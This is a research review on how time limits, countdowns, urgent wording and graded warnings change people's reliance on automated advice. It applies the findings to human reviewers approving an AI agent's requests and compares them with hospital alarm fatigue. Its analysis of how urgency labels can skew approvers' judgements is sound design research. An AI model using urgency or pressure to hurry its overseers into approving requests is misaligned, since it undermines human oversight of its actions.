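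In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft studied a task much like approval, in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. These participants caught fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25, according to Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*.

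Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide on simulated drone attacks, with and without AI advice. They report no effect of the time limit on how often participants attacked. The clear-cut scenarios left little room for an effect, because participants attacked in 96% of the cases that justified it and 2% of those that did not. The overall attack rate also does not measure how often participants followed bad advice. The shorter limit slightly lowered how responsible participants felt for their decisions, from 73.3 to 70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. AI advice lowered it more, from 75.2 to 69.1.

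### When following the machine is sensible

Greater reliance on an AI system under time pressure can reflect good judgement as well as automation bias. A person who has seen two faces for 2 seconds has more reason to defer to a face recognition system than one who has seen them for 10, because the person knows less while the system is just as accurate. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the system's advice raised participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points after a 2-second view and 12 after a 10-second view. Participants would have done better still by always deferring, which would have made them right in 92.3% of trials.

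For numerical estimates, it is possible to work out how much reliance is sensible. If a person's errors and the machine's are independent and neither consistently guesses too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_m²)

where σ_p and σ_m are the typical sizes of the person's and the machine's errors. When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If time pressure makes the person's errors larger, the best weight rises.

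In the pathology experiment, unaided estimates missed the true value by an average of 13.6 points without the time limit and 15.3 points with it. If the AI system was about as accurate as an unhurried pathologist, the best weight to give its advice would rise from 0.50 to 0.56 under the time limit. The observed weight rose by almost the same amount, from 0.48 to 0.54. That rise is no larger than a careful person's might be, but it does not prove that the pathologists weighed the advice well, because the assumptions are generous and the measure is imperfect. Average errors were smaller with the AI system's help, at 11.7 points without the time limit and 12.2 with it.

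Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found that relying on AI advice can save much time with little loss of accuracy. Participants solved logic puzzles to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with on-screen timers and some without. A score of 1 means a participant always chose the best medicine, and acceptable choices earned half a point. "Bad advice followed" is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants adopted.

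| AI advice | Timers | Score | Time per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 s | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| Before the person's answer | No | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% |
| Before the person's answer | Yes | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |

When people had advice from the start, they followed much more bad advice under the timers, but their score barely fell and they needed only about half the time. Without advice, working at a similar speed lowered their score by 0.15 points per puzzle. The harm the timers did to the decisions of people with advice therefore looks large when measured by the rise in bad advice followed, but very small when measured by score.

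In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith recruited 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, a task at which unaided people do little better than chance. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI system's advice was wrong half the time. Participants gave a first answer, saw the advice and then answered again. In one condition, they earned a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

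Under that limit, participants were less likely to replace a wrong answer with correct advice or to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy also fell slightly. They spent about 20 seconds on each review, compared with 30 without a limit, so they gave up time they could have used. One participant wrote that in the timed cases they simply went with the AI system's decision, which is no more accurate than tossing a coin when the advice is right half the time.

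Some participants also saw explanations written by ChatGPT. Without added pressure, these explanations helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice, but the benefit disappeared under the time limit. The explanations alone could not show which verdict was correct, because ChatGPT could write one for either verdict on the same review.

A growing queue more closely resembles the pressure an approver faces during the day. *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people served arriving customers with help from an algorithm. The task was to recommend jokes, and according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, roughly 400 people took part. People were reasonably more willing to take the advice when the algorithm was better, but they were also more willing when customers arrived faster. Those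 with the better algorithm made better recommendations than people without one, while those with the worse algorithm did slightly worse. Advice sped up the work only when the algorithm was good and the load was high. Under those conditions, people increasingly defaulted to the advice as the session went on.

The case for deferring is much weaker for approvals than for faces or jokes. Following a face recognition system means accepting its judgement on the same question the person has to answer. When an agent asks to run a script, following it means approving, even though the request is not an independent judgement that the script is safe. In the earlier example, 2% of requests are harmful and a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. If a wrongful rejection counts as a loss of 1, approving everything would be right 98% of the time but would lose an average of 2.0 per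 request. A hurried reviewer whose d′ had fallen from 1.5 to 0.8, but who kept the right threshold, would still do better, losing an average of about 0.87.

Deferring to a script's label can be reasonable if the label comes from a separate, accurate check. But a reviewer who always defers will catch only the harmful requests that the check has already caught. An organisation that employs the reviewer to find the check's mistakes then gets no benefit from the review, even if overall accuracy is high.

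### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in ways that explain much of the disagreement.

| Study | Shortage of time | When advice came | Quality of advice | Result with less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 s instead of 10 s to inspect and answer | Before inspection | 85% correct | More errors, no sign of greater reliance |
| Rieger and Manzey | 4.5 s instead of 9 s to inspect | Before or after inspection | High or low reliability | Aid made up for lost time only when advice came after |
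| Hua and colleagues | 2 s instead of 10 s to view, unlimited time to answer | After a first answer | 92.3% correct | More changed answers, no significant rise in accepted errors |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 s instead of no limit | With the image, two weeks after an unaided estimate | Accurate on about half of the images | More reliance, no more overturned correct judgements |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Timers on screen, not enforced for each puzzle | Before or after a first answer | Best choice about 60% of the time | More bad advice followed when it came first |
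| Haduong and Smith | Bonus only within 30 s | After a first answer | 50% correct | Worse use of both good and bad advice |

People who form their own view first have something to compare with the advice. In the puzzle experiment, the timers increased how often participants followed bad advice, by 18 percentage points when the advice came first but only 8 when it came after an answer. Participants whom the researchers classed as heavy reliers gained most from answering first. On hard puzzles under time pressure, they scored 0.70 when they answered before seeing the advice and 0.55 when they saw it at once. But answering first took longer, at 55 seconds per puzzle under the timers instead of 41.

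Cutting the time to look at a case also differs from cutting the time to respond to advice. A shorter look leaves people with less evidence of their own, which gives them a reason to defer. But people who lack time to reconsider after seeing the advice may stick with their first answer. Work by Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) supports this distinction. According to Swaroop and colleagues, it found that less time before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance, while less time to revise that answer usually reduced it. The effects also varied between tasks.

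Good machines also make few errors for participants to catch, which limits the evidence. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, each participant saw only two bags in which the aid had missed a weapon, both near the end of a block. A missed weapon is the equivalent of a harmful request that an automatic check has marked as safe, so there is the least evidence about the error that matters most. Researchers can collect more cases by making the machine less accurate, as Haduong and Smith did, but participants may treat a machine that errs half the time differently from one that rarely errs.

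Most of the participants were also novices. Pathology staff with more experience relied less on the AI system. Reliance was about 0.06 lower with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15). However, experience does not fully protect people from the effects of time pressure, since the professional 757 pilots still missed more conflicts when they were short of time.

### Less time is not the same as a signal

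These experiments mostly vary how much time people actually have. Rieger and colleagues showed both groups a countdown, so the difference between the groups comes from having 5 seconds instead of 10, not from seeing a clock. Hua and colleagues removed the photographs after a fixed time, so staying calm could not give reviewers longer to look at them. Rosbach and colleagues combined a real limit with a visible countdown, so their design cannot separate the effects of the two.

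Unlike the other experiments, the second puzzle experiment did not cut the time available. Both groups had 20 minutes, with no deadline for any single puzzle. One group saw a timer showing how much of the session was left and another that counted down a suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, turned red at zero and kept counting into negative numbers. That group worked much faster, so the result concerns the effect of displayed countdowns more than that of real time shortages.

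The habit of working fast may outlast the signal that prompted it. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off between five-minute shifts. People who had already worked under the timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared. The timers did not significantly increase reliance on advice that came first, possibly because this habit had blurred the difference between timed and untimed shifts.

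The evidence on real time limits applies best to approvals by a reviewer with a long queue. It cannot show whether a red "Critical" label would stop a reviewer with plenty of time from reading the whole script.

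## Experiments on countdowns, urgent wording and graded warnings

To isolate a signal's effect, researchers have to keep the task and the available time the same and change only what people see, hear or are told. They have done this with card games, visual search, online shops and alarms, which vary in how closely they resemble approving an agent's request.

### The same time, described differently

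A remark about time can affect decisions even when the time available stays the same. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, DeDonno and Demaree (2008) had 163 students each draw 100 cards from four decks. Players had to learn from experience to avoid two decks that paid well per card but lost money overall, and to choose the two that paid less per card but made a profit. Everyone had two seconds to choose each card. One group read that this was usually enough time to learn the task, and the other read that it usually was not. Students in the first group drew an average of about 61 cards from the profitable decks, compared with about 55 in the second group and the 50 expected from random choice. The gap did not change significantly during the game, although the students read the message only at the start.

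Every group in the experiment read something about time, so the reassurance may have helped as much as the warning harmed. The warning also implied that the students would probably fail, which could discourage people in a way a countdown would not.

*The impact of clock timing on VDT visual search performance* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared sessions of equal length with and without a visible clock. In each session, 21 students spent four minutes counting the Es in grids of 128 letters, all E or F. They took 25.6 seconds per grid with no clock, 23.6 with a clock counting up and 22.8 with a clock counting down. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions, but with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a loss of several percentage points.

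In a second phase, the researchers gave each grid its own countdown and removed the grid at zero. They based the limits on how long each student had needed for a correct answer in the first phase. Students got 83% of the grids right with the most generous limit. With the tightest, they got 67% right and reported more fatigue. In this task, a real limit did measurable harm, while a clock that only showed the time made people about a tenth faster without detectable harm.

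Among people working without AI advice, the on-screen timers in the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues did more harm than the four-minute clock, perhaps because they set a pace for each puzzle. They allowed 60 seconds for a puzzle that otherwise took 86, whereas the four-minute clock covered about ten grids and set no target for any single grid. A 60-second countdown beside a script that takes five minutes to read is more like the puzzle timers.

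Countdowns can also help. Ghafurian, Reitter and Ritter (2020), in *Countdown timer speed*, studied 15-second delays in which people could only wait. In an experiment with 421 people, faster countdowns led to greater satisfaction and more rational decisions, even though the wait was the same length. This result is relevant to screens that make a reviewer pause before approving, where the countdown marks the end of a wait rather than a deadline.

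### Countdowns on offers

Online shops use countdowns to get people to say yes, and researchers have tested them in many randomised experiments. *Temporally Designing the Consumer Experience* (Hmurovic, 2020) reports 26 studies of time-limited online offers, most of which compared an offer with a countdown to the same offer without one. In 17 of the studies, participants said how many dollars they would pay. Fifteen of these found no effect, one found an increase, and one found a decrease under some conditions.

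Hmurovic also pooled the comparable tests. Effects are in standard deviations, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

| Outcome | Tests | Effect of the countdown | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived time left to buy | 12 | −0.90 | −1.00 to −0.81 |
| Amount people would pay | 18 | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.03 |
| Stated likelihood of buying | 9 | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.12 |
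| Actual purchases | 2 | −0.07 | −0.17 to 0.03 |
| Willingness to pay, rated against a typical price | 3 | −0.31 | −0.50 to −0.11 |

The first row shows that people understood that time was short, so the null results can't be explained by people overlooking the countdown. Knowing this did not make them value the product more, and shorter countdowns slightly lowered the amount they would pay. *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* (2023), the journal version of this work, likewise found no consistent advantage for time-limited offers over identical offers without a limit.

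Hmurovic's review of 34 earlier studies, mostly of printed advertisements, found mixed results, and only half of those studies included a comparison offer without a restriction. In a 1997 experiment by Inman and colleagues, a time restriction made people more inclined to buy at a 20% discount but less inclined at 5%. If an urgency label affected reviewers the same way, they would approve more good requests and fewer bad ones. However, in the next experiment in that series, the restriction made no difference at 5%, and another team found that time limits had no effect at any discount size.

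Countdowns can also make people suspicious. In *The Time is Ticking* (2023), Tiemessen had 245 people shop in a simulated store with no offers, with a discount, or with a discount and a deceptive countdown, where the deal continued after the timer reached zero. Discounts and countdowns could both affect which product people chose, but the countdown could also make the discount less appealing. Some participants did not mind the countdown, while others called it manipulative. In *Beyond the Shelf*, which reports four experiments on online shopping, signs that time was short made people more inclined to look for the same product at other shops. A reviewer who reacted that way would look for more information before approving, which is probably the opposite of what the countdown's designer intended.

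Shoppers have good reason to doubt a countdown because they know the shop wants their money. Reviewers may trust a countdown in their own company's software more, at least until they notice an error in it. The shopping results are therefore better evidence that people can ignore a countdown than that reviewers will ignore one.

Accurate countdowns can also cause harm. In *Paging Inspector Sands*, Kapoor and Magesan (2014) studied timers added to pedestrian crossings to show when the traffic lights will change. Cars struck fewer pedestrians, but more cars hit each other, and total collisions rose. The researchers conclude that it would be better to hide the timers from drivers. Drivers and pedestrians seem to have used the same accurate information differently, perhaps because some drivers sped up to beat the light. Reviewers in an approval queue might also differ, with some using an accurate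 countdown to plan a proper check and others using it only to finish before zero.

### How urgent a sound or a colour seems

Designers of alarms need to know how urgent a signal will seem before they put it in a cockpit or a hospital ward. Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991) had listeners judge warning sounds that differed in features such as pitch, speed and rhythm, and showed that designers could raise or lower perceived urgency predictably by changing them. Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993) then measured how strongly individual features mattered, using a power law that psychologists also apply to loudness and brightness:

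perceived urgency = k × (size of the feature)^m

Here k is a constant and m measures how quickly urgency grows as the feature increases. For the speed of the pulses, m was about 1.35, so doubling the speed makes a sound seem about 2.5 times as urgent. For the number of repetitions, m was about 0.5, and for pitch it was about 0.38. To make a warning seem twice as urgent, a designer could speed up the pulses by two-thirds, use four times as many repetitions or raise the pitch about sixfold. Such scaling is meant to match how urgent a warning seems to how urgent the situation is, so that a minor fault doesn't sound as urgent as a fire.

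Colour also affects how serious a warning seems. Braun and Silver (1995) found that red conveyed more hazard on product labels than green or blue, and that people followed a warning more often when it was printed in red than in green.

People tend to respond faster to sounds that seem more urgent, as Haas and Casali (1995) found with warning signals played in noise. But a quick response to a sound mainly shows that someone noticed it. An approver who notices a request sooner still has to decide whether to allow it, and a faster-pulsing sound contains no information about that.

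Using urgency to win back people's attention raises the same problem. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) tested whether more urgent alarms and favourable hearsay about the alarms' reliability would get people to answer unreliable alarms more often, and described the result as a reversal of the cry-wolf effect. Whether a higher response rate is an improvement depends on which alarms people start to answer. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true, and a person who can't tell which answers 40 at random. On average, they answer 10 true alarms and 30 false ones. If a harsher sound doubles their response rate, they answer 20 true alarms and 60 false ones. The extra responses may be worthwhile if missing a true alarm does much more harm than answering a false one, but the person is no better at telling the two apart.

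### Showing how sure the system is

A likelihood alarm display has several levels that show how probable it is that something is wrong, whereas an ordinary alarm is either on or off. The levels give people a reason to treat some alarms differently from others.

The automatic check in the earlier example marked 18 of 20 harmful requests and 49 of 980 benign ones as "Critical". Suppose it could split those 67 requests into red and amber groups by the strength of the evidence.

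| Label | Harmful requests | Benign requests | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 14 | 5 | 74% |
| Amber | 4 | 44 | 8% |
| None | 2 | 931 | 0.2% |

With a single label, every marked request has a 27% chance of being harmful, and a reviewer who cannot inspect the requests has to treat them all alike. If a wrongful approval is five times as bad as a wrongful rejection, refusing makes sense whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in six. The reviewer should therefore refuse all 67, which causes 49 wrongful rejections and 2 wrongful approvals, for a total loss of 59. With two labels, the reviewer should refuse only the red requests. Wrongful rejections fall to 5 and wrongful approvals rise to 6, for a total loss of 35.

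The advantage depends on how much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal. If it is 100 times as bad, as in the earlier examples, even an 8% chance of harm is far too high to accept, so the reviewer should refuse both groups and gains nothing from the second label. A reviewer who took amber to mean "probably fine" would let through four harmful requests that a single alarm would have stopped. Two levels are still useful if the reviewer has time to check some requests, because they show which ones to check first.

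Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) introduced likelihood alarm displays and tested them on people doing two tasks at once. Participants tracked a moving target while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system used colours or synthetic speech to show how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and use the likelihood information, without necessarily adding to their mental load.

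Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared likelihood alarms with ordinary on/off alarms, again alongside a second task. People trusted the likelihood alarms more, followed them more often and did better at both tasks. Some participants could also check an alarm against the underlying data. Being able to check improved decisions about alarms with both systems, but it worsened performance on the second task for people with on/off alarms. It did not do so for people with likelihood alarms, who performed best when they could also check.

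These displays grade how likely a problem is, whereas the tiers in hospital software often grade how severe it is. If reviewers aren't told what the colours on an approval screen represent, they may read "very likely harmful" as "decide quickly".

### Urgent wording

Phishing messages are a useful comparison for approval requests because they are written to look legitimate and get a click. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed each of 25 people 12 fake text messages written for that person. Participants ranked the messages, marked the point in the ranking above which they would click the link, and explained their choices.

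Eight people brought up urgency or fear. Two said it made them more likely to click, and one of them explained that a warning about suspicious activity on a university account made them want to fix the problem at once. The other six said it made them less likely to click, and one described urgency as a way to get people to "shut off your logical brain".

These remarks cannot show how often urgency works. The researchers did not vary urgent wording at random, and people who say they distrust pressure may still give in to it on a busy day. All the messages were fake, so more suspicion always counted as better judgement. In an approval queue, some urgent requests are genuine, and a reviewer who distrusts them all will wrongly reject the ones that matter most.

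The two reactions match the two ways of reading a "Critical" label in the signal detection example, as a reason to approve or as a warning. Relevance may influence which reading people choose. Participants said they would click on 38% of job-related messages but fewer than 20% of those about hobbies or social media posts, and one bank employee said a message looked just like the fraud alerts at work. An agent's approval request has the same kind of relevance, because it arrives inside a work tool and concerns the reviewer's own project.

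### When an AI system asks or warns

*Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (Shajari, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent asked people for help with and without time pressure. Thirty students watched the agent play Pac-Man, and every so often it asked them which way to go. In one five-minute round, they could take as long as they liked to answer. In the other, the agent ignored any advice that took longer than five seconds. Half of the students did the round with the five-second limit first.

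Afterwards, 8 of the 15 students who had started with the timed round agreed that their self-confidence had decreased, compared with none of the 15 who had started with the untimed round. Trust in the agent was about the same in both groups, at 11 and 10 out of 15. Shajari and colleagues suggest that working with the agent without time pressure first let people see the value of their own contribution.

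The five-second limit was real, so the experiment tested time pressure rather than a signal of urgency alone. Every student played both rounds before answering the questions, so the two groups differed only in the order of the rounds. The researchers did not measure whether the advice was good. The loss of confidence could still matter for approvals, because in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people switched to the system's answer much more often when they were unsure of their own, whether or not the system was right. A reviewer who gets mostly hurried requests in the first weeks with an agent might start to defer to it in the same way, though nobody in the Pac-Man experiment had the chance to defer.

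In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) changed the content of alerts instead. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers that described four drones and had to click any number that became critical. Before each 17-second scene, they received a briefing on some of the problems to come. One group then heard a voice assistant that announced problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other group heard an assistant that shortened alerts about problems the briefing had covered, for example to "battery low" without the drone's number, and used the time saved to announce problems that participants did not expect.

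People with the adapted alerts caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for the other group. A signal detection analysis showed that they had become better at telling real problems from false ones, with no reliable change in their general readiness to click. Most of the gain came from scenes in which the briefing had covered few of the problems, where detection rose from 74.5% to 86.0%. The difference was largest for problems that arose late in a scene. People caught 89.5% of these with the adapted alerts and 47.3% with the ordinary assistant, which had used up its speaking time and announced none of them.

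Shortening the alerts did little harm, as people found the right number after 95.3% of the incomplete alerts and 97.9% of the complete ones. Das and colleagues caution that their assistant simultaneously changed which problems it announced, when it announced them and how fully, so they cannot say how much each change contributed. The assistant also knew what the briefing contained, whereas an agent asking for approval would have to guess what the reviewer already knows. If it guessed wrong, it could leave out a fact the reviewer needs.

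For the payment page, a comparable alert would be "this script also deletes the order archive". Unlike "Critical", that gives the reviewer a new fact to judge.

### What carries over to approvals

None of these experiments randomly added AI-generated urgency to approval requests and counted both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, so they offer only indirect evidence. A visible countdown will probably make reviewers faster, since timers did so in both the letter search and the puzzles. Its effect on accuracy probably depends on whether the pace it suggests leaves enough time for the check. Urgency could increase or decrease approvals, because some of the people who reacted to urgent messages were trusting and others suspicious, and because countdowns mostly failed to persuade shoppers.

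This kind of split can mislead anyone who looks only at averages. In the signal detection example, a "Critical" label might lead half of a team to think that the consequences of refusing are three times as bad, and the other half to think that harm is three times as likely.

| | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful rejections | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the label | 11% | 39% | 60% |
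| Half who take it as a reason to approve | 31% | 16% | 83% |
| Half who take it as a warning | 2% | 69% | 31% |
| Whole team with the label | 17% | 43% | 57% |

The label increases both kinds of error but barely changes the team's approval rate, so a manager who looks only at that rate might miss the effect. Each reviewer is still as good as before at telling harmful requests from benign ones, but the reviewers now disagree about what the label means. As a result, a d′ calculated from their combined errors would fall from 1.5 to about 1.2, which could be mistaken for a sign that they were reading the scripts less carefully. A manager could identify the real cause only by comparing each reviewer's errors with and without the label.

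## Hospital alarms and medication alerts

The experiments on countdowns and wording lasted minutes or hours. Nurses and doctors receive alarms and alerts throughout their careers, and a missed one can kill a patient, so the best evidence on how repeated signals affect people over time comes from hospitals. Most of this evidence comes from observing staff at work rather than from experiments, which makes it hard to tell why someone responded slowly.

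### Many alarms, few that need action

A bedside monitor raises an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors of 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

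Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% false. Even brushing one's teeth can set one off. Many of the true alarms did not call for treatment. Of the 168 that correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

An alarm can be correct without being actionable. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured validity and actionability separately at a children's hospital. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside.

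| Unit and alarm | Alarms | Valid | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, heart rate | 194 | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| Intensive care, blood oxygen | 197 | 82.7% | 38.6% |
| Intensive care, all types | 1,014 | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| General ward, heart rate | 266 | 87.2% | 0% |
| General ward, blood oxygen | 590 | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| General ward, all types | 1,431 | 38.9% | 1.0% |

Better sensors could remove many of the ward's oxygen alarms, but they would barely change the heart rate alarms, which were nearly all valid but almost never mattered. A warning on an approval screen could fail in the same way. If an agent's job is to clear temporary files, a label that correctly reads "Deletes files" will appear on every request, so it won't help the reviewer judge any of them.

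More recent counts are similar. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, counted about 13.5 million alarms in the intensive care units of a large German hospital between 2019 and 2021. They cite earlier work in which fewer than 23% of such alarms were actionable. Their own definition of an actionable alarm is stricter than Bonafide and colleagues' because it requires an intervention within a set time and does not count examining the patient. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. Children outside intensive care can each generate up to 152 alarms per day, and as few as 1% of these are clinically important, according to *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019).

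### Do many alarms slow people down?

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was there. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. Times in the table are in minutes, and the last column comes from a statistical model.

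| Unit | Recent non-actionable alarms | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Modelled response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| General ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
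| General ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

Modelled response times rose with exposure in both units. On the ward, however, the median response time was about the same after 80 or more earlier alarms as after a few. The slower responses became slower, and after 80 or more earlier alarms a quarter of all the ward's responses took almost an hour or longer. A manager who tracked only the median would have missed these delays, and one who tracked only median review times for approvals could miss a similar group of neglected requests.

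The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or illness. A nurse who is busy with another child might arrive late and also leave a loose sensor unfixed, causing more alarms. Nurses may also learn which patients have unreliable sensors. If one child's monitor has given 80 false alarms, the next is probably false too, and a slow response need not come from fatigue.

Bonafide's team then ran a larger video study, which Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) summarises. It covered 38 nurses and 100 children, whose monitors generated 11,745 alarms. Only 50, about 1 in 235, were actionable. This time the researchers could adjust for several influences at once, and the number of recent non-actionable alarms no longer predicted how quickly nurses responded, though other circumstances did.

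| Circumstance | Response time | Response time otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min |
| Nurse caring for one patient only | 3.5 min | 10.6 min |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min |
| Patient on the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min |
| Earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min |

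Several of these differences make sense if nurses estimate how likely an alarm is to signal danger. They responded faster to the most serious alarms and to patients whose earlier alarms had mattered, and more slowly when a relative was there who could call for help. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses make these judgements by intuition. The effect of staffing has a simpler explanation, which is that a nurse with one patient is less often busy elsewhere. How long nurses had been working also affected their responses, which may reflect ordinary tiredness rather than anything about alarms.

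In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) found similar selectivity in a Dutch neonatal unit where each infant had a private room. They recorded ten infants for 2,369 hours and counted a response if a nurse entered within 90 seconds. When no nurse was already in the room, nurses responded to 26% of critical alarms. Compared with a low-oxygen alarm, the odds of a response were 47% higher for a slow heart rate and 65% lower for a ventilator alarm. The odds also rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted.

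The 26% response rate understates how many alarms nurses eventually attended to, because it excludes responses that took longer than 90 seconds. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted 10 seconds or less, while nurses who came within the 90 seconds typically took 55, so many alarms ended before anyone could have arrived. The nurses also carried devices that showed every critical alarm, and in a questionnaire they reported checking these and considering the infant's history before deciding whether to go.

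### Deaths after missed alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. According to ECRI, a patient safety organisation, 80 of the patients died, 13 permanently lost some function and 5 needed extra care or a longer stay.

The 82% fatality rate applies only to reported events, not to all missed alarms. Hospitals report most such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert, Issue 50* warns that the reports cover a small share of actual events and cannot be used to determine their frequency or trend. Hospitals are more likely to investigate and report a death than an unanswered alarm that caused no harm. Other counts differ widely. ECRI cites 216 alarm-related deaths that manufacturers reported to the US Food and Drug Administration between January 2005 and June 2010, and 35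 in reports to Pennsylvania's patient safety authority since 2004.

The reports show that alarm failures kill people. The main contributing factors included missing or inadequate alarm systems, unsuitable settings, alarms that staff could not hear everywhere and alarms that someone had wrongly turned off. Fatigue may have led someone to turn an alarm off, but it can't explain why an alarm was never audible, so it would be a mistake to attribute all 80 deaths to alarm fatigue.

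A 2010 case fits the idea of fatigue more closely. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died after a cardiac arrest. Several low heart rate alarms had sounded before the arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. If the staff's memories were accurate, they had not consciously noticed the alarms and so never judged them unimportant.

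### Why doctors override medication alerts

Medication alerts are closer to approvals than alarms are, because a doctor who overrides an alert lets the order go ahead. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's other medicines and known allergies. If it finds a conflict, it shows a warning, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning.

Doctors override most medication alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite a range of 49% to 96% in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. Prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the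 system had given its highest severity rating, "very severe", according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

Many of those overrides were probably right. Pharmacists at the teaching hospital recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of these recommendations. Nearly half of the alerts concerned one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software also checked for conflicts over too long a period and did not use relevant details about individual patients.

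*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* likewise found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. It cites earlier research in which up to 84% of overrides were appropriate. If doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts and 84% of those overrides are appropriate, 144 are mistakes. If only 3.2% of the overrides need correcting, 29 are mistakes. The override rate is 90% in both cases, so, like an approval rate, it is a poor measure of the quality of decisions.

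An override can also mean that the doctor has partly followed the advice. In Medina, the most common reason physicians gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). However, physicians entered these reasons while prescribing, and a doctor in a hurry may choose any reason that closes the alert.

### More reminders, lower acceptance

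Ancker and colleagues studied why clinicians stop accepting alerts. They analysed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. The reminders recommended care such as vaccinations and diabetes tests. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

The researchers distinguished two forms of alert fatigue. Under cognitive overload, people receive too much information to pick out what is relevant. Under desensitisation, an alert works well at first but loses its effect as people get used to it. Overload calls for fewer useless alerts, while desensitisation might call for changing how alerts look.

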